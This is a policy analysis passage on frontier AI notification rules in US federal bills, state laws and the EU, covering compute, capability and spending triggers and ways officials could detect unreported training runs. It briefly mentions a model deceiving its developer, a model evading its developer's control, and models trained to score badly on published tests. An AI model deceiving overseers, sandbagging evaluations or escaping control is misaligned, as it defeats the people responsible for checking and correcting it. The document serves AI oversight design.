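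The office could not have required developers to test for dangers outside the listed categories. A model's tendency to deceive its developer, for example, would have mattered only if it contributed to one of those risks. The bill also required officials to measure danger against what a person could do without any covered frontier model. If similar models were already widely available, a new model could have failed this test even if it gave an attacker no additional capability.

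Each year the office would have had to tell Congress how many reviews it had conducted and how they had ended, but not how many notifications it had received. Since officials could choose which notifications to review, readers could not have told whether ten reviews came from ten notifications or from a hundred.

The bill would also have required developers to report how they followed the office's testing and security standards, and owners of very large data centres to report their locations. These reports might have given officials earlier hints of a new model. But the bill set no dates for the developers' reports, and officials could not tell from a data centre's location what its owner was training.

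### What the states require

State legislatures acted before Congress did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report includes details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

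The developer posts the release report on its website and can wait until launch day to do so, so the state may get no advance warning. California also requires developers to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours. Officials receive an incident report only after something has gone wrong, and a developer whose models cause no incidents never has to file one.

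New York also requires the largest developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners. Officials learn whom to contact, but not which models a developer is about to release. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The state laws strongly influenced the main federal bill of summer 2026. In June, days after President Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They turned part of it into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced with four other members on 23 July. The House sent the bill to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press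 release from Obernolte's office, calls the bill a risk-based national framework.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

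Between June and July the sponsors brought the bill closer to the state laws on several points. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the June draft, found that the draft excluded every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the states used revenue only to identify large developers. It also found that the draft did not count a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident. The July bill covers developers of any size and counts such deception as an incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

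The July bill also remained stricter than the state laws about which incidents count. Under the state laws, incidents such as the theft of weights generally count only if they cause actual harm. The federal bill would have counted any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of such a model. Officials would therefore have heard about near misses, which are probably more common than disasters and could help developers prevent disasters.

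All frontier developers would have had to publish a report before or when they deployed a new or substantially modified model. The report would have included basic facts about the model and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, with their results. Developers could have removed trade secrets and security information from the public version, but would then have had to send the Commerce Department a complete copy. A developer that supplied a model confidentially for security reasons could have delayed publication, provided Commerce received the report by deployment.

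Under the FRONTIER Act, unlike S. 5616, giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation did not count as deployment. A developer could therefore have brought in independent testers first and included their work in its report. Later AI notification laws could usefully copy this exception.

Large developers would also have had to register with Commerce. The bill would have forbidden them to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement would have had to give only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models or training runs. This requirement was weaker than a licence, because the bill gave Commerce no power to reject a complete statement on the grounds that a model was dangerous. Developers would have had to renew the statement every year, or sooner if they transferred ownership of a frontier model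 or the information changed materially.

Registration could also have come late, because a company would have had 90 days to file after first qualifying as a large developer. A company that had already passed both financial thresholds when it started its first run above 10²⁶ operations could have trained for about three months before giving officials even its address.

Every three months, or on another schedule that Commerce had agreed to, large developers would have had to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Of all the bill's regular reports, these summaries were the most likely to alert officials to a powerful unreleased model. But a developer could have finished a model in early January, used it internally for six weeks and released it in late February, before the next summary was due at the end of March.

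The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Commerce, counted from when they had good reason to believe it had happened. State attorneys general could have asked for these reports and the quarterly summaries.

### A power to stop releases without a duty to announce them

The FRONTIER Act would have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These included a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control.

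According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order could have lasted 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals only on a new finding. The developer could have asked for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and could then have gone to court.

These time limits applied to emergency orders, so they did not create a waiting period before every release. A developer that had received no order could have published its report and released its model on the same day, leaving the Secretary no time to read the report and act before the release. The 30-day rule for CFIUS declarations avoids this problem.

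The bill would also have required very large developers to hire independent verification organisations, private assessors licensed by Commerce, to examine how they managed catastrophic risk. The assessors would have had continuing access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would have reported to Commerce at least every six months. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have had to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

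An assessor inside the company might well have known about an unreleased model long before officials could learn of it from a website. But the assessor had to make an urgent referral only if it considered the danger imminent and catastrophic. A developer could have gone ahead with an ordinary release without waiting for the next six-monthly report.

Putting the assessors in place would also have taken time. The bill gave Commerce up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and gave developers a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If Commerce had used all 180 days and issued a licence immediately afterwards, developers could have waited until about 18 months after the bill became law.

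The July bill would have overridden state requirements on the same subjects. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. ARI objected that the bill would override the state laws immediately, while the market for private assessors would take years to develop. There would have been some federal oversight in the meantime, because the bill included reporting duties and an emergency power. But some of those duties also needed time to begin, so the timing was still a weakness.

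ARI also complained that the bill left developers to decide whether to release models that posed a serious threat. The emergency power means that is not entirely true, but the Secretary could have used it only against an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would still have decided whether to release a model that was dangerous but did not pose such a risk.

### Testing and permission

In the autumn, Congress considered stronger measures. In their September letter, ARI and other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and for independent evaluations before developers deployed models, internally or to outsiders. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving multiple AI agents. They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress.

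Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The next day, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

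That month, opponents blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to new models, compared with a maximum of 30 under the order. The extra time is useful if tests take longer than a month, or if officials need to repeat them after the developer fixes a problem. It also makes customers wait longer for models that turn out to be harmless.

Three further proposals were under discussion by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

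The first is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, from November. Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. It keeps the private assessors, so the regulator would still depend heavily on the information they passed on.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law. It also relies on independent verification organisations for testing, so a shortage of assessors could delay releases even if the regulator worked quickly.

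The third is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs' office, announced an outline on 19 November. Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues call the Act the only bipartisan bill of the three.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities or the resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight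 of the work.

A separate notification would matter less if evaluators had offices in the company, since they would probably hear about a new model from the people building it. They would also see the model itself, while officials reading a notification under S. 5616 would have started with the developer's own test results. But this oversight requires many skilled staff, and it works only for companies the government has already identified. Officials could learn from a mandatory notification when another company needed evaluators.

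### When officials would hear about a model

The table compares the main rules and proposals. It leaves out incident reports and registration because officials don't learn from either that a particular model is about to be released.

| Rule or proposal | Who must act | Before which step | Required wait | Who receives the information | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers are invited to take part | Wider release | None; government access can last up to 30 days | Federal government | None under the order's text |
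| S. 5616 (2024) | Anyone seeking to deploy a covered model | Giving outsiders access | None stated; a review could take 90 days | New Commerce office | Prohibit deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | All frontier developers | Deployment, or at the same time | None | The public | Emergency suspension or restriction |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers of advanced models | Internal or external deployment | Until the model has been tested and meets federal standards | Government evaluators in the company | Block release |
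| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Release | Until approval | New Commerce regulator | Refuse approval |
| California SB 53 | All frontier developers | Deployment, or at the same time | None | The public | None |

Of these, only S. 5616 contains a true duty to notify the government before release. The July FRONTIER Act and the California law require publication, and the MONITOR Act requires permission. The SAFE AI Act combines testing with safety standards and a power to block.

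Suppose a large developer finishes training a model on 1 March. Its engineers start using the model the same day to write software and run experiments, and customers get access on 1 June.

Under the President's order, if the developer chose to take part and offered the full 30 days, the government's access would begin on 2 May. Under S. 5616, the developer could have sent its notification on 31 May. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a quarterly summary might have mentioned the model's internal use during the spring, but the release report would not have been due until 1 June. The MONITOR Act would require the developer to get approval before 1 June, so it would have to apply earlier.

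In all these cases, the engineers could have been using the model for weeks or months before officials examined it. The examination would come too late to prevent theft of the weights or harm from internal use during that time.

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly require government testing before 1 March, when the engineers first used the model. "Internal deployment" would need a careful definition, because developers constantly run unfinished models during training to check their progress. If every trial counted, evaluators would have to test the model before the company could. A rule could instead apply when staff first use the model for ordinary work, or when they first let it act on company systems without a person approving each step.

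Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028.

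## What should trigger a duty to notify: compute, capability or a control list

Most AI reporting laws and bills apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, usually 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14409 instead uses a secret test of what a model can do, and CFIUS uses export control lists. Legislators could also base the duty on how much money a developer earns or spends.

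Ideally, a developer could apply the trigger without help and before training a model. The trigger would also pick out the models most likely to do harm, and officials could update it quickly as the technology changed. No trigger in use meets all four criteria, so legislators have to decide which shortcomings to accept.

### Estimating compute from a plan

A developer can estimate its training compute in advance with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training data). The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to pass one token through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European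 Commission's research service.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10¹³). The formula gives 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³, or 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below a threshold of 10²⁶. The developer also plans a later training stage to improve the model's reasoning, which adds 10 percent more operations and brings the total to 1.056 × 10²⁶. The developer must report if the law counts both stages, but not if it counts only the main run.

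The EU and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both count later training. Erben and colleagues would also count it in principle, but would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless officials asked about them. Under that rule, the developer in the example might leave out the later stage and stay below the threshold.

The choice of method can matter as much. Across 23 models, estimates based on chips and running time differed from the formula's by an average factor of about 1.4. If the chip records in the example gave a figure 1.4 times the formula's, the main run alone would come to 1.34 × 10²⁶. The study recommends reporting both figures and using their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is 1.14 × 10²⁶.

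These disputes affect only runs close to the threshold, and a law can settle most of them by stating what counts. It should say, for example, that N includes only the parameters a model uses for each token. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses a fifth of them for each token needs the same compute as the model in the example.

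Three to 12 months before training, developers know roughly how much compute they will have, and they settle the design one to three months before. The study gives several estimates of when they can be confident of crossing a threshold, ranging from a few days to four weeks before the run. A 30-day wait that began only then would delay nearly every run. A law with a waiting period would have to accept reports based on less certain plans and let developers correct the reports later.

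### Does more compute mean more danger?

Compute is a good guide to how accurately a model predicts text, a weaker guide to its average score across many tasks, and a poor guide to any single ability, including the dangerous ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, whose arithmetic scores stayed close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, nobody could have predicted from compute alone when the model would become able to add.

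The same amount of compute also produces better models every year. The article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer in January 2027 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in January 2024 using a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below even the EU's threshold.

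Sometimes the compute needed falls faster. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding. OpenAI had put more effort into training the model to reason, which it did after the main training run. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, with these techniques, a main run a tenth of the size can produce the same performance.

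A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs*, this can pass on powerful abilities with a fraction of the operations. The operations used to train the stronger model do not normally count towards the new model's total.

It can be hard to separate training from making the training data. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to find each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search for moves, because its results were tailored to that program, but not the compute used to make synthetic data that other developers could reuse. For a model built from several existing models, they would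 count the compute of the largest one, and they acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

Finally, a finished model can often give better answers if it computes for longer on each question, and that extra compute does not count toward the training total. Adding the compute from use would not fix this, because a popular model's use over its lifetime can take several orders of magnitude more computation than its training did. An ordinary chatbot with a hundred million users would then rank above a dangerous model that a few engineers run in private.

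These weaknesses are serious, but developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. New dangerous abilities will therefore probably appear first in models well above the compute threshold. Models trained with less compute may later gain the same abilities, and a compute trigger will miss those that fall below the threshold. The trigger is better suited to giving officials early warning of new abilities than to tracking them once they have spread.

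Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, which would leave their models more prone to errors. That is unlikely if crossing the threshold only means filling in a form, since this would burden a developer far less than releasing a worse model. It is more plausible under a law like the EU's, where crossing the threshold also triggers continuing safety duties.

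### How many models are over the line

In a count from about June 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly announced models that probably used at least 10²⁵ operations, and it could not rule out that another 22 did too. Only two models had estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), and Epoch AI labels the second estimate speculative.

The numbers must be much higher by now. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models a month above 10²⁵ during 2024. Even at that pace, the total would have reached about 70 by December 2026. For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 projection was about 10 models in the slow scenario and about 80 in the fast one.

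Those projections count each large training run once, however many versions the developer later builds from it. A law that required a report for every version would produce many more reports.

The largest models now far exceed both thresholds. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold. This is an outsider's calculation from likely chip numbers, so the true figure could be quite different.

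Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch AI's middle projection is right, even 10²⁶ now covers more than that. But efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, because they allow smaller runs to produce equally capable models. Legislators need to decide what the reports are for. The threshold should rise with the largest runs if they want early warning of new abilities, but fall if they want to know about every model with a certain ability. A lower threshold would also require enough staff to read the additional reports.

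### Compute in the rules on American investment abroad

The Treasury already uses training compute to decide which investments Americans must report. Its outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, cover American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI and certain other technologies. Investors must notify the Treasury of some deals involving an AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations. The rules ban such deals if the system was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

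These thresholds are much harder for an investor to apply to another company's model than for a developer to apply to its own. Epoch AI says its outside estimates may be wrong by a factor of three at best and 30 at worst. Suppose an investor estimated a Chinese model's training compute at 10²⁴ operations, and the estimate could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁵, so the deal might need no report, need one, or be illegal. The investor can ask the Chinese company for its records before paying, but it has to trust the answer.

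In December 2025, Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act extends the programme to more countries, such as Russia and Iran, and to more technologies, such as supercomputing. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), it also lets the Treasury Secretary set the technical parameters for AI, so officials can change a compute threshold without new legislation.

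The Treasury has since proposed a much simpler test for China. Its draft rule of October 2026 would bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, 2026). It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad.

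The draft may still change, since the public can comment until 7 December 2026. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* puts the deadline for the final rules at about March 2027. The current compute thresholds apply until the Treasury issues those rules.

If the Treasury adopts the draft, the size of a Chinese model will largely stop mattering. That makes sense for a ban, because a government that wants no American money in a sector has little reason to distinguish large models from small ones. A domestic reporting law needs that distinction, because officials would struggle to find the few important reports if every AI developer had to file one.

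### Testing what the model can do

The test behind Executive Order 14409 measures models' cyber abilities, which are a much closer measure of danger than size. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order put the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in charge of developing a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for those abilities. The agency's director makes the final decision on which models are "covered frontier models". A model that could break into well-defended networks should meet that definition even if it is small, and a huge model should not qualify on size alone.

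But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. A reporting law based on capability would need a separate test for every danger legislators were concerned about, and would miss any danger nobody had thought to test for.

Developers also cannot check their own models against a secret threshold. Officials share it with them only "as appropriate", The Next Web reported, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the wider framework. Other developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. That works while the review is voluntary, but under a compulsory rule developers would have to ask officials whether they needed to notify. A company that honestly but wrongly believed its model fell below the threshold could break the law.

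There are good reasons to keep at least some of the tests secret. Developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have never seen, and the questions might be useful to an attacker. The government can also revise a classified benchmark without the public consultation that usually goes with federal standards.

The benchmark would need frequent revision. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, had the cyber abilities that leading closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. If only the leading closed models met a threshold in January, an open-weight model might therefore meet it by August.

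Capability tests suit a duty to report before release better than a duty tied to training. Before a training run, a developer can only forecast the model's scores, and forecasts are least reliable for abilities that appear suddenly. The developer can test unfinished versions during the run, but some abilities may appear only after later training or once the model has tools.

### Spending and revenue

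A test based on money is easy to apply in advance because company accounts show what a developer earns and spends, and developers budget for very large training runs before starting them. The bill that became New York's RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. California applies its fuller duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

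These filters keep universities and small companies out of the system, but they are only loosely related to danger. More efficient methods reduce a model's cost as well as the number of operations used to train it. To illustrate the savings from reasoning techniques, Epoch AI compares two models that perform equally well. The main training run costs about $200 million for one and about $20 million for the other, and each needs another $2 million of later training. The cheaper model would fall well below the New York bill's cost threshold, though the other would exceed it.

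Revenue is a weaker measure than spending, because a well-funded start-up can spend billions before it sells much. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned $40 million would not have counted as "large", however advanced its model was. Spending is a better sign that a company can do a very large training run, provided the law adds up the spending of affiliated companies, as that bill did.

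Amounts fixed in dollars also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The FRONTIER Act's top tier required $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Some of Anthropic's spending presumably went to serving customers rather than development, but the comparison still shows how quickly a high threshold can become ordinary. Chip performance per dollar has also grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. After three years at that rate, $100 million would buy about 3.3 times as much computation.

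### The withdrawn control on model weights

For a few months in 2025, an AI reporting law could have based its trigger on the export control lists, as CFIUS does. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover published weights. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

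The control would have affected CFIUS filings too, because a developer with such a model would have counted as having a critical technology. If a foreign investor had then sought a board seat, and sending the weights to that investor required a licence, the parties would have had to declare the deal. Commerce planned an exception for companies based in certain allied countries, but CFIUS disregards most licence exceptions, so even a Japanese investor might have had to file.

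Without the control, the weights do not set off the CFIUS technology trigger. A deal may still need a declaration because the developer has another controlled product or because a foreign government owns a large share of the investor, but neither test depends on how powerful the model is.

A domestic reporting law that relied on the same lists would have lost its main entry in May 2025. The rule also limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, and much of the opposition was about the chips. A reporting duty tied to the list could therefore have disappeared because of an unrelated trade dispute.

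A control list would also have had the weaknesses of a compute threshold, because Commerce had to describe the most dangerous weights in terms that exporters could apply, and it chose a threshold number of computing operations. Legislators who want that trigger can write the number into the reporting law, so that a change in export policy does not remove it.

### A simple trigger for the report, and tests for what follows

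| Trigger | Can the developer apply it alone? | Can it know before training? | Does it follow danger? | Can officials update it quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, if the law says what counts | Yes, within a margin of error | Roughly, but it misses efficient models | Yes, if the law lets them change the figure |
| Classified capability test | No | No, it can only forecast | Closely, for the abilities tested | Yes |
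| Spending or revenue | Yes | Usually | Loosely | Yes, if the law lets them change the amount |
| Export control list | Usually | Yes, if the list has a suitable entry | Only as well as each entry does | Often not |

Compute is the best trigger for a duty to notify, and capability tests are the best way to decide what should happen after notification. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as a filter that leads to closer examination. CFIUS uses ownership similarly. A foreign government's 49 percent stake in a buyer does not make a deal dangerous, but it is easy to check, and officials judge the danger once the parties have filed.

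Suppose a law required a short report on any run whose planned total, including later training, exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The developer in the earlier example would report 1.056 × 10²⁶ before it began. Once the model was finished, the developer would run a published set of tests, and government specialists could add classified ones. If the model showed no dangerous abilities, the developer could release it without further delay. If the model proved good at designing viruses or breaking into networks, the law could require a waiting period or extra security. Officials would already know about the model and could apply a secret threshold themselves, so the developer would not have to guess where it lay.

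Under this design, a developer reporting a harmless model has to do little more than fill in a form and run some tests. Legislators can therefore set the threshold low enough to allow for measurement error. Two honest estimates of the compute used in the same run can differ by a factor of two, so a government that wanted to know about every run above 2 × 10²⁶ operations could set the threshold at 10²⁶.

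Dangerous models below the threshold are harder to deal with because, without a report, no one would be prompted to test them. The New York bill partly addressed this by also covering models distilled from those above its thresholds. The EU can add a smaller model to its category, but only if officials know the model exists.

A law could go further and require developers to run the published tests on any model above 10²⁵ operations, and to report any such model that scored above a published level. Developers could apply this rule themselves, and officials would receive reports only on the models that did well. The main risk is that a developer trying to avoid a high score would test half-heartedly or train the model to do badly on the published questions. The law would have to specify how thoroughly developers must test, and officials would need to repeat some of the tests.

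Officials would also need the power to raise and lower the compute threshold. California's law requires a state department to review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Department raise the bill's compute and money thresholds. Raising the compute threshold would keep the number of reports manageable as training runs grew. But the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions no power to lower the thresholds. Without that power, Commerce would have had to ask Congress for a lower compute threshold if a new method let developers build dangerous models with a tenth of the compute.

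## How a government could find training runs that nobody reported

A developer that passes a reporting threshold may report too low a figure or report nothing. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Officials can compare a reported figure with other facts about the run, but if a run goes unreported, they must first discover that it took place, much as the Treasury's search team must discover a deal before it can ask about it.

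### Checking a reported figure

Officials can check a reported amount of compute by making their own estimate from the electricity the run used and comparing it with the estimates based on model size and on chip records.

Suppose the developer in the earlier 100-day example used 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations but reported 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's threshold. If each of the ten thousand chips drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run used about 33,600 megawatt-hours of electricity. A run of the reported size would have needed about 8,600 megawatt-hours on the same chips.

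That fourfold difference would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that the developer lied. Even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance, and this developer would fall below that threshold. Officials could still request the measurements behind each estimate when the difference is threefold or more.

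The EU is already entitled to much of this information. All providers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, must document the compute, training time and energy they used, and the AI Office can ask for the documents. But the providers supply all these numbers themselves, and officials would have trouble detecting false numbers that were consistent with each other.

Cloud companies could provide independent evidence about developers that rent their computers. The companies already record how many chips each customer has, how the chips are connected and how long the customer keeps them, for billing and maintenance. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggests a large training run.

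These records are more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving that one happened. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten thousand of them can perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. The rental record would therefore show that the customer could not have passed 10²⁶ operations on those chips, but not whether it had passed 10²⁵, because the chips might have spent weeks idle or running a chatbot. Data on the traffic between chips would help distinguish training from other work. Customers can also rent from several companies at once, so officials would need to combine the companies' records.

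European officials would have trouble getting the records because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company for the data and submit it as proof. That could make honest reports more credible, but a developer that had reported nothing would have no reason to take part.

A more ambitious proposal is for chips to log their activity for inspectors to read. This could reveal false reports and runs that nobody reported. The technology was not available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, and it would require governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world to cooperate.

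### Looking for the computers

An unreported training run still needs chips, a building and electricity, and the developer usually has to arrange these months in advance. Officials could therefore look for organisations that are able to do a large run and ask them what they are using their computers for.

A government could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, including who owns those customers and what they want the rented chips for. Banks make similar checks to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers training highly capable models. A cloud company knows about a big reservation before the work starts, so these checks could give officials early warning. Officials would also get false alarms, because a customer may want the same chips for scientific computing or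 for running a finished model.

Customer checks do not help with a developer that owns its data centres. They are also weaker when the cloud company develops AI models itself, since it would be reporting on its own work.

Owners of large clusters could report them directly, as BIS proposed in 2024, and some companies publicise their chip purchases anyway. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If all of them worked on one run at the speed assumed in the 100-day example, they would pass 10²⁶ operations in just over eight days. Officials can learn from such an announcement which company to watch, but not whether or when a run will take place. A company may also exaggerate to impress investors, or say nothing to keep its plans private.

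Records of chip sales could fill some of those gaps. If sellers had to report large orders, officials would see a company building up capacity before it switched the chips on. But the recorded buyer may not be the organisation that uses the chips. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips that Nvidia had shipped to Megaspeed. Officials who relied on sales records would also need a way to check where the chips were after the sale.

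Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, and its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its size. Electricity records can show when it starts operating and how heavily it is used. Neither source reliably shows whether the computers are training a model, because answering customers' questions also uses a great deal of power. The 100-day example run would draw about 14 megawatts, which could easily go unnoticed within the normal load of a much larger site. Erben and colleagues would use more intrusive monitoring only as a last resort, for high-risk companies that officials suspect of persistent fraud.

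### What employees and finished models can reveal

Employees may know about a training run while it is still being planned. They can also explain its purpose, which satellite images and sales records don't show. The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel for them in November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders, can use it anonymously. Mätzler mentions two other channels, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models.

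A tip may be mistaken or come from someone with a grievance, so officials have to check it. An anonymous tip is harder to check if officials cannot ask follow-up questions. Few people may know a run's total compute, and those who do may not know whether the company has reported the run. An AI office could help with the latter problem by telling developers to inform their technical staff of what the company has filed.

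Once a model is on sale, officials can test it, and its scores give some indication of how much compute went into it, because more compute generally makes a model more accurate. The tests need no confidential information, and officials could use them for spot checks on models that developers say are well below the threshold.

Comparing a new model's test scores with those of older models would often mislead officials looking for unreported training runs. Better algorithms let newer models match older ones with far less compute, so officials would suspect an efficient developer of hiding a huge run. A model distilled from a stronger one could cause the same mistake. A developer could also hide a large run by training the model to do badly on known tests. Test scores are therefore a reason to ask for a developer's records, but weak evidence without them.

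### How far a short list would help

An acquisition involves at least two parties, who sign a contract and often have to tell a company registry, lenders or shareholders. Journalists may also write about it. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre needs no such agreement, and once it has the chips and power, outsiders may not notice when a run starts.

Officials searching for unreported training runs would have far fewer places to look than CFIUS does. CFIUS identifies thousands of potential unfiled deals a year, while BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its AI thresholds in 2024. An AI office could assign each such company to a particular official, who would get to know its data centres, chip orders and usual release schedule.

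In a May letter to the White House on model reviews, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) similarly argued for selecting developers instead of individual models, because an AI system's abilities come from the base model, the software around it and compute together. Focusing on developers also makes sense when searching for unreported training runs, since officials can know about a company before they know anything about its next model.

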